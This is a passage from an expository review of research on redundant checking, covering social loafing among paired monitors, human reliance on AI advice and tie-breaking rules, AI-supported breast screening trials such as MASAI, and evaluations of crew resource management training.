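People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, or 78%. Those with a partner checked 85, or 59%, which is a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners covered 125, or 87%, counting every diagnosis that at least one of them checked. That was more than people covered alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with 36 participants there were only about nine pairs. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137, so loafing eliminated roughly half of the expected gain.

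Having a partner lowered each person's checking by 19 percentage points, close to the 15 that Sagan assumed for each additional guard. His guess about the first extra person was therefore realistic, at least for this task. The experiment cannot settle his dispute with Bunn, which was mainly about larger groups.

The gap between the two conditions grew during the 48-minute session, as people working alone checked slightly more often and those with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs were clearly ahead at the beginning, but most of their advantage had disappeared after about eight minutes. This is worrying because real monitoring shifts last for hours, although it would be rash to extend the trend that far. The automation in this experiment also never failed, because the researchers wanted people to trust it as operators trust real systems. They therefore measured how often people checked,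 not how many faults they caught.

### Individual feedback as a remedy

Cymek's next pair of experiments, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included automation failures for participants to find. Participants again did several jobs at once, including monitoring an automated system alone or with a partner. Cymek told some of the people with partners that only the team's performance would be evaluated. The others expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment.

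When only the team's result counted, people in pairs made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Between them, the two partners found no more failures than one person. When people in pairs expected individual feedback, each checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pairs together found more than one person did.

By the earlier break-even calculation, a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second, independent person only if one person working alone would find at least about 89% of the failures. If the detection rate was lower, the partners in Cymek's experiments must also have been missing the same failures. The difference matters because feedback can restore effort but won't help two people see a fault that is hard for everyone to see.

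The remedy is easy to apply, because participants changed their behaviour when they merely expected feedback and got none during the task. It also fits the theory, since it removes the condition that nobody can tell who did what. An organisation can do the same wherever software records who opened which reading. This is harder when a pilot is supposed to glance at an altimeter, because a glance usually leaves no record. A single session also can't show whether people would keep responding after months of routine feedback.

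### Checks done one after the other

Loafing in sequential checks seems to depend on how reliable the first checker is. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer had been highly reliable, but not when that reviewer had been less reliable.

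Later work on ultrasonic images of a copper part suggests that people judge their partner by results more than by reputation. Researchers told some second inspectors that the first inspector was highly experienced, and told others only that they were working with another person. The first inspector had found 66% of the flaws in the images. Both groups could see that many flaws remained, and they found about the same number as each other. In another experiment on the same task, people who believed that somebody would inspect the part after them did no worse than people working alone.

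Cymek and Manzey then compared blinded and unblinded checks in the simulated chemical plant, where people again had other jobs to do while checking. In the blinded version, neither inspector loafed. In the unblinded version, the second inspectors saw the ratings of a very reliable partner and checked substantially less themselves, without putting the saved effort into their other work. They also missed more of the defects that their partner had missed. The first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their ratings, did not cut back. In both versions, pairs still checked more and found more defects than people working alone, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second inspector but did not eliminate it.

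Cymek's 2024 experiments gave participants no other jobs. They searched blurred, speckled images for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F. They moved a small sharpening window over each image, so the computer could record how much of it they had uncovered and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained a target. A coloured frame warned people when they were taking too long, but they could keep searching. In the blinded experiment, nobody saw a partner's marks. In the unblinded one, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be all correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stop, leaving nine targets unmarked.

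| Share of targets found | Blinded, whole session | Unblinded, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Pair combined | 71% | 67% |

In both experiments, the pairs found far more targets than people working alone, but the individual members of the pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone. The blinded pairs did slightly better than the 64% expected from two independent people who each find 40%, because each member happened to find a few more targets than people did alone. Two independent people with the members' actual scores would be expected to find about 73%, a little more than the pairs did, so the pairs did not exceed 64% because partners were good at finding different targets.

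The unblinded check did change how people worked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, but only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. Second inspectors raised an average of 0.4 false alarms per session, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors and 1.6 for people working alone. Pairs as a whole raised more false alarms than people working alone (3.0 versus 1.6 in the blinded experiment and 4.3 versus 1.6 in the unblinded one), but these were still few for 320 images.

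Cymek suggests that second inspectors loafed less here than in the chemical plant because they had no other jobs to attend to. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Each experiment had about 20 people per group, enough to detect a large amount of loafing but not a small one.

The way Cymek formed the pairs also limits what the unblinded result means. The partners' computers were not connected, and she combined their results afterwards. Second inspectors therefore saw scripted marks instead of those of a real first inspector, who would have found fewer than half of the targets. Because the scripted marks were never wrong, the experiment could test whether people who trusted a partner too much made omission errors, but not whether they would commit commission errors by approving a partner's mistakes.

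### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with a machine. Their 42 participants looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, again using a sharpening window. Some worked alone. The others believed that Panda, an industrial robot arm they had watched moving over a tray of boards, had already inspected each board and marked the faults. The researchers had actually placed the marks, correctly marking every fault in the first three quarters of the session and leaving five unmarked in the last quarter.

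People who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five faults, while people who worked alone found 4.2. The researchers report this difference as significant (p = .029), but they appear to have used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .07, so a larger study is needed to confirm the finding.

Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each image and spent equally long on it. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the window as usual but paid less attention to what it revealed. They compare this to pilots who look at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode is wrong. If they are right, a manager who checks that staff spend enough time on a second inspection could miss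 the problem, as could experiments that measure loafing by time and area alone.

As with Skitka's aid, the robot's overall contribution was large. People working alone found about 80% of the faults and missed about 19 of 96. A person who kept all of the robot's marks and added 3.3 more would miss fewer than two. But the experimenters had set the robot's accuracy high, and the person was there to catch what it missed. If people had searched as well after the robot as they did alone, about 0.8 faults would have gone undetected instead of 1.7. Their reduced attention therefore roughly doubled the number of faults that both the robot and the person missed.

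It is unclear whether this is social loafing or automation bias. People may have tried less because they had a partner, or they may have stopped expecting faults after seeing the robot mark 72 in a row correctly. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed another group who saw the same marks but believed a person had made them. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a partner. The experiment found no loss of performance when the partner was a robot, but participants tended to report less effort with the robot than with a human partner or alone.

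### Which designs kept the benefit

Pairs of people clearly outperformed individuals in the sequential checks, whether or not the checks were blinded, and in parallel monitoring when each person expected individual feedback. They did not clearly outperform individuals in parallel monitoring when only the team's result counted, or in Skitka's simulated cockpit.

Blinding alone cannot explain this pattern, because the partners who monitored the chemical plant in parallel could not see each other's checks either, and they loafed. People doing blinded sequential checks did not loaf, even though Cymek had also told those in the image-search experiment that only the team's result would count. One possible explanation is that a sequential check gives each person a complete job to finish, such as a folder of images, whereas someone monitoring in parallel can let an item pass without leaving a job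 unfinished. Another is that the parallel monitors were watching automation that hardly ever failed, while the image searchers knew there were targets to find. None of these experiments compared parallel and sequential checks on the same task, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

Blinding is still useful when the first inspector is very reliable and the second has other work to do, because second inspectors slackened most under those conditions. It also prevents them from copying a mistake. But it hides their partner's errors, and seeing those errors seems to keep people alert. Airport security uses a method that might provide both advantages. Its scanners insert fake images of weapons into some bags, mainly because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Fake faults could also show a second inspector that there is something to find and provide a score for individual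 feedback. Cymek recommends considering them for inspection tasks, although her experiments did not test them.

Pairs also use about twice as much labour. In the blinded image search, a pair spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 for one person. Cymek did not test one inspector with twice as much time, which would be a fair alternative to adding a second. She thinks people would have found more targets under less time pressure, so some of the pairs' advantage may have come from the extra time. More time would not help when an instrument gives a false reading or one person consistently overlooks a fault, but in a hurried search, slowing down may take less labour than adding a second inspector.

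## Trials that combine human and AI judgements

In the experiment with the robot arm, people saw the machine's marks before they searched. With most AI systems that help with decisions, a person likewise sees the AI's recommendation before making the final choice. The alternative is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them with a rule. The person then doesn't have to decide how far to trust the AI, but also has no chance to notice that its answer is wrong.

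### Breaking ties between a person and an AI

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. Their rule, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie by answering the question, also without help from the AI. Either way, at least one person has independently chosen the final answer, which matters where law or ethics requires a human to be responsible.

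Suppose that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The procedure can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%.

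These add up to 82.6%. A majority vote of all three, as in Condorcet's theorem, would give the same result, because a third vote cannot change the outcome once two agree. But here the second person answers only the 38% of questions on which the first person and the AI disagree. In another 6% of cases, the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, so the error goes undetected.

The AI would be right 80% of the time by itself, so the two people add only 2.6 percentage points. If each person were right 60% of the time, the procedure would be right 74.4% of the time, and using the AI alone would be better. With an AI this accurate, each person has to be right more than two thirds of the time for the procedure to improve on it.

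When people see the AI's advice first, the result depends on what they do when they disagree with it. If p is a person's accuracy and a is the AI's, and people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they will be right with probability

pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah

Here h is the share of right advice that people accept after initially disagreeing, and f is the same share for wrong advice. Berger and colleagues found average values of about 34% for h and 20% for f. With these values, advised people in the example would be right 75.4% of the time, better than the 70% they manage alone but worse than the AI.

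### Results from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions, for example, and members of the public had tried to spot deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews. In each dataset, some judgements came from people working without AI and others from people who had seen its advice. The researchers formed every possible pair of unaided judgements and worked out what the tie-breaking procedure would have decided for each pair.

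Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice. Tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

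The advantage came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer in only 34% of these cases. An independent tie-breaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of them.

Advised people who had started with the right answer rejected the AI's wrong advice 80% of the time, whereas tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The tie-breakers had not seen that answer, so they cannot have been deferring to it. The cases the AI got wrong seem to have been hard for them too.

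When the AI was right, tie-breaking was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice, and when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the overall gain was roughly three times the loss. Tie-breaking is therefore better if all errors are equally bad. But an organisation that considered endorsing an AI's error more than about three times as bad as rejecting its correct answer would do better with advice.

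On average, the first person and the AI were both right in about 56% of cases, only the AI was right in 21%, and only the person was right in 13%. Applying the tie-breakers' success rates gives an overall accuracy of about 77%, the same as the AI's alone. This rough calculation uses rounded figures, and the result varied between datasets, but it suggests that tie-breaking mainly avoided the accuracy lost when people overrule good advice. If so, the case for including people rests less on average accuracy than on accountability and the risk that the AI will fail in new conditions.

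Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why people handle advice badly. People may be unable to tell right advice from wrong, or they may be too reluctant to accept any advice. The measure of how well they tell right from wrong is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h and f are the rates at which they accept right and wrong advice, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The average rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice give a d′ of only about 0.4. People were also too reluctant, since they rejected most advice from an AI that was usually more accurate than they were. With the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, accepting more of its advice would have been enough to match the tie-breaking procedure.

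The result also depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, the least accurate third of people scored 17 points higher than with AI advice when their tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, they scored about one point lower than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and save its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

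However, nobody in these datasets was working under the tie-breaking procedure. A doctor who knows that a colleague will settle disagreements might take less care with the first reading, as people did in some of the experiments on social loafing. The colleague would also know that another doctor and the AI had disagreed on every case she received. Either of these could change the results by an amount that re-pairing old judgements cannot show.

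### Second opinions

A second opinion might help people who struggle to judge an AI's advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's predictions, 15 of which were correct. Some also saw the opinion of another person who had read the reviews without the AI.

These second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer and felt more confident when they were right. In a second experiment with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The results were similar, so the content of the opinion seems to have mattered more than its source.

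This is less surprising given that Lu and colleagues chose the people who supplied the second opinions by how often they agreed with the AI. One group disagreed with it on about 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only five, so at least nine of those 14 objections were mistaken. A better second adviser could have produced a better result, but even a good one will sometimes object to an AI that is usually right.

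In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion. The option alone again lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance. But among people who used it at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance if the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. This is promising, but people who chose to ask may have differed from those who didn't. Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people who had no such option, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

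### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 cases. Each participant had one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. They answered first, saw the advice with short explanations, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases, so the AIs in larger panels were no more accurate.

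Three AI advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy in predicting income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy in predicting dates rose from 64% to 68%. The difference in predicting reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. With only about 30 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, so it doesn't show that five advisers are worse than three.

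The AIs were also less varied than five separate products might be. They were all decision trees, a simple kind of model, and the researchers had trained them on samples of the same 500 cases. Their errors probably overlapped, and if so, a fourth and fifth tree would add little information.

Agreement within the panel had a large effect. The table shows how people responded to a panel of three AIs when they initially disagreed with its majority.

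| Task | Accepted a right majority: unanimous / two to one | Kept their own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

People followed a unanimous panel much more often than a split one, whether or not it was right. In the income task, they gave up a correct answer about four times in five when all three AIs were wrong. One dissenting AI made them much more willing to keep their correct answer. With five AIs, a single dissenter also made people less likely to follow the majority when predicting reoffending and dates. But when the panel split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before.

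Following the unanimous panels of five was usually sensible because they were highly accurate. The danger is that people treat the answers of three similar models as three independent pieces of evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba observed agreement as it arose instead of assigning it at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the others in ways that affected people's answers.

### Groups that discuss the advice

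Discussion might help a group notice bad advice, since only one member has to spot the problem and persuade the others. An early test, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, 2023), compared groups with individuals, both using an AI model to assess the risk that defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation.

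The following year, Chiang and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding a language model that played devil's advocate in the discussion. They found some evidence that groups used an AI's recommendations more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against them. The single dissenting AI in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels had a similar effect on individuals, although its dissent was an ordinary prediction rather than an assigned role. A devil's advocate that always objects gives no information about whether the recommendation is wrong, so it can help only by making people reconsider. It could also lead them to abandon right answers, as the second opinions did.

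Experienced teams can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments for 23 practised players in nine teams, each with two AI teammates. On one type of question, the players first conferred and answered without the AIs. They then saw both AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and discussed what final answer to give.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have scored 59.4%. Always choosing the right AI to trust would have scored only 77.6%, so the players contributed something beyond picking the better AI. Every team had AI help, so some of the improvement may instead have come from discussing the question a second time.

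Teams gave up a correct first answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

The players were right to take agreement between the AIs seriously. A researcher who watched recordings of the matches reported that whenever teams changed an answer because the AIs agreed, the new answer was correct. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure, unless the teams that were misled gave other reasons for changing their answers, or no reason. Teams that relied on the AIs' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Over a tournament, players became much better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed. Participants in most of the other experiments saw one AI for a single session,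 so they had little chance to learn when it was likely to fail.

### Breast screening with two readers

Breast screening is a much larger test of these ideas, because many countries already use two human judgements. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading requires twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

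An AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, join them as a third reader, or advise them. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested the first two arrangements. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI assessed it separately. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, while the two radiologists found 250. When the AI served as a third reader, it could send a mammogram to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement was superior to ordinary double reading.

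This is close to Berger and colleagues' procedure, with a meeting instead of the tie-breaker. But because two radiologists still read every mammogram in the study, it shows what the AI could contribute, not how carefully a radiologist would work if the AI were the only other reader.

In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study tested AI as an adviser to the radiologist. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* discusses it alongside ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used AI both to advise radiologists and to decide how many of them would read each mammogram.

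| Study | What the AI did | Comparison | Cancers found, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two radiologists | Two radiologists | 1.04 |
| AI-STREAM | Supported a single radiologist | One radiologist | 1.14 |
| MASAI | Set the number of readers and supported them | Two radiologists | 1.29 |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the designs, because the studies had different comparison groups, populations and software. The review pools the three results but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. Routine programmes have also reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a rise in detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark. In Germany, among 463,094 women, the figures were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither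 comparison was randomised, so other differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gain.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it randomly assigned women to one of two complete screening procedures and then followed them to see which cancers had been missed. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedures and the cancers that screening found.

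In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the image before turning on the marks. They were told to recall any woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

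The procedure therefore combines advice with a rule for deciding when to use a second person. Berger and colleagues' rule calls for another person when a human and an AI disagree, whereas MASAI's did so when the AI gave the image a high risk score, before anyone had read it. Most cancers were expected to have the highest score, 10. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers did. In ordinary double reading, the second radiologist spends about nine tenths of their time on mammograms with lower scores.

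| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings with the AI and 2.4 without it. The trade-off between detection and false alarms differs from the one in the earlier screening calculation, which assumed that either reader could recall a woman. The Swedish radiologists could refer doubtful cases to a consensus meeting.

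Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have harmed the woman. Detecting these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. MASAI's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found by screening. Some are new, but Lång and colleagues report that 20–30% showed highly suspicious signs when researchers reviewed the previous mammogram.

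The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that, given the saving in labour, they would accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% met that criterion. The result is compatible with a useful reduction in interval cancers but does not establish that AI reduces them.

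A large reduction in interval cancers was perhaps unlikely. If only 20–30% of them are visible on the earlier mammogram, better reading could have prevented roughly 19 to 28 of the 93 in the control group. A difference of 11 would be a good share of those, but it could easily be due to chance.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355), while specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found by screening, and an AI that found harmless cancers would also raise this figure.

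Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, but the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. The procedure may have found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later, it may have found some that would never have surfaced, or the groups may have differed by chance. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this pattern to suggest a genuine benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, only 21 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of types other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive. Later screening rounds should help to settle the matter, because fewer cancers should be left to find in the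 AI group if the AI led to earlier diagnoses.

### Testing a whole procedure

A laboratory experiment can show whether people check less when they have a partner, but not whether a hospital should change how it works. MASAI's radiologists used the AI for 20 months as part of their ordinary work. Only about one woman in 150 had a cancer to find, whereas in Cymek's search experiments one image in ten contained a target. If some radiologists relaxed when they saw a low risk score, the results already include that effect. They also include the 342 mammograms that the software failed to process, which went to standard reading. The trial measured labour and false alarms as well as missed cancers, and an organisation needs all three to choose between procedures.

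We don't know which part of the procedure worked. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, the risk scores or the instruction to recall women in the top 1%, or because they had fewer images to read. They also knew which procedure they were using. All 16 worked at one unit and most had years of experience, so a programme with less experienced staff might not do as well with a single reader.

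The AI procedure might have had a smaller advantage over two readers who worked independently. In both groups, whenever two radiologists read a mammogram, the second could see the first one's assessment. Cymek and Manzey found that second inspectors sometimes made less effort under this arrangement. German screening uses two independent readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

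A further trial could separate some of these effects by keeping the same rule for single and double reading but hiding the risk scores from a random half of the single readers. If the readers who couldn't see the scores found more of the cancers with low scores, that would mean seeing the scores made the others less careful.

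## Evaluations of teamwork training, from attitudes to accidents and deaths

The MASAI researchers judged a screening procedure by counting the cancers it missed. Most researchers who evaluate teamwork training instead ask trainees what they thought of the course, test what they learned, or watch them work together soon afterwards. Only a few have looked at whether accidents or deaths became less common.

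### Four levels of evidence

Researchers usually sort these evaluations using a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, a training specialist, introduced in the 1950s. The lowest level is *reactions*, or whether people liked the course and thought it useful. The second is *learning*. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) divides learning into knowledge and attitudes, such as whether a captain agrees that juniors should question his decisions. The third level is *behaviour*, either at work or in a realistic simulation. The highest is *results* for the organisation, such as fewer accidents.

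Training can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A captain could enjoy a CRM course, correctly answer every question about listening to his crew and still ignore a flight engineer who warns him about the fuel. Even if captains start to listen, accidents will become rarer only if captains who didn't listen were causing some of them and the people who speak up are usually right. Training can also work at a higher level after failing at a lower one. Some of the pilots who called CRM "charm school" may have begun to cross-check anyway because their instructors insisted on it.

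Effects also tend to be smaller at the higher levels of evaluation. Suppose training improves teamwork by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), and each standard deviation of teamwork improves patients' outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations. If training helps patients only through better teamwork, its total effect on their outcomes is 0.2. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 25 times as many participants as detecting an effect of 1, which may partly explain why so many evaluators stop at the lower levels.

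### What the reviews found

*Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses. The evidence on learning and behaviour was mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether the training had made any organisation safer. A 2001 review had reached the same conclusion about safety.

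Other reviewers have combined results statistically, in meta-analyses. They usually express an effect as *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a normal curve and *d* is 1, the average trained person does better than about 84% of untrained people.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations of CRM. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 evaluations in acute hospital care.

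| Level | O'Connor and colleagues, 2008 | O'Dea and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 4 out of 5 | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Attitudes | Large effect | Small effect (d = 0.22) |
| Knowledge | Medium effect | Large effect (d = 1.05) |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Large effect (d = 1.25) |
| Results | Not analysed | Insufficient evidence |

A d of 1.25 would put the average trained person's teamwork above that of 89% of untrained people. Hospital staff's behaviour changed a lot while their attitudes hardly changed, which is odd because CRM courses are supposed to change behaviour partly by changing attitudes. The two figures may come from different groups of staff, because not every study measured both. Staff may also have approved of teamwork before the course, leaving little room for their questionnaire scores to improve. More worryingly, observers may have been scoring the exact behaviours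 that trainees had just practised.

Many of the original studies were small and brief. The US Navy's earlier evaluations of CRM, for example, had an average of 49 participants and measured effects immediately after the course. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether gains last. Many evaluations also lack a control group, so some of the improvement could come from taking the same test twice. McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues included only controlled experiments in *The effectiveness of teamwork training on teamwork behaviors and team performance* and still found positive effects across 72 training programmes with 8,439 participants, so practice at the test is unlikely to explain all of the improvement in teamwork.

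*Saving Lives*, by Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016), reached the most favourable conclusion, that team training in health care improved all four levels, with d between 0.37 and 0.89. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Team training for healthcare staff can reduce patient death, medical errors*, the meta-analysis covered 129 studies with 23,018 participants and found reductions of 15% in deaths and 19% in medical errors. Two years earlier, O'Dea and colleagues had found insufficient evidence on patients' outcomes, but they had far fewer studies because they included only CRM-type courses in acute care.

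According to *Transforming health care one team at a time*, weaknesses in the studies' design and reporting limit what anyone can conclude about patients. Having more studies doesn't fix this. If most hospitals were improving anyway, that improvement will tend to look like an effect of the training in uncontrolled studies, and combining those studies gives a more precise estimate with the same bias.

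Hughes and colleagues also found statistical support for the sequence Kirkpatrick's scheme predicts, in which training improves learning, learning improves behaviour at work, and better behaviour improves results. However, well-run hospitals might do better at every level for other reasons, which would produce similar correlations.

Hughes and colleagues found that training programmes with feedback were less effective than those without it. This seems to conflict with Cymek's experiments, in which people who expected individual feedback monitored automation more carefully. But getting feedback during a course is different from knowing that somebody will check your own work, and programmes that give feedback may also differ from the others in ways that affect the results more than the feedback does.

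The evidence on results is even thinner in other industries. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, De Boer and colleagues, 2017) examined 42 publications on CRM in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. All but one gave safety as a goal of the training. A few claimed benefits for the organisation, but none had tested them to the reviewers' standard, which required a control group or a before-and-after comparison, basic statistics and sound measures.

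### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

Helmreich and colleagues argued in 1999 that counting accidents would not produce strong conclusions about CRM in any finite period, because accidents are too rare and training programmes too varied.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that untrained crews have one serious accident per million flights and that training prevents a fifth of these accidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to observe about 350 accidents among untrained crews and 280 among trained ones, which would take about 350 million flights in each group. Even if training prevented half of all accidents, they would need about 46 million flights in each group.

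Researchers could reach such numbers only by combining many airlines over many years. But one airline's CRM might be a seminar with management games, while another's includes simulator flights and a yearly refresher, so researchers could not tell from the combined result whether either course worked. Changes in aircraft and air traffic control over those years would also affect the accident rate.

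Incidents that stop short of an accident are more common, but crews report them voluntarily, and nobody knows how many go unreported. A course that made crews more open about their mistakes could increase the number of reports while making flying safer.

Helmreich and colleagues therefore proposed to judge CRM by attitudes and by behaviour on the flight deck. They preferred to measure behaviour with line audits, because crews who coordinate well in a graded simulator session may not do so on a normal working day. In a line audit, observers watch crews on ordinary flights, and nothing they see can be used against the pilots. Such audits had shown that CRM changed behaviour as intended when it included simulator practice and training repeated at set intervals.

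Some airlines taught crews to verify and acknowledge every change to the flight computer, and to fly manually rather than reprogram it when they were busy. The audits also found that a significant proportion of pilots did neither on ordinary flights.

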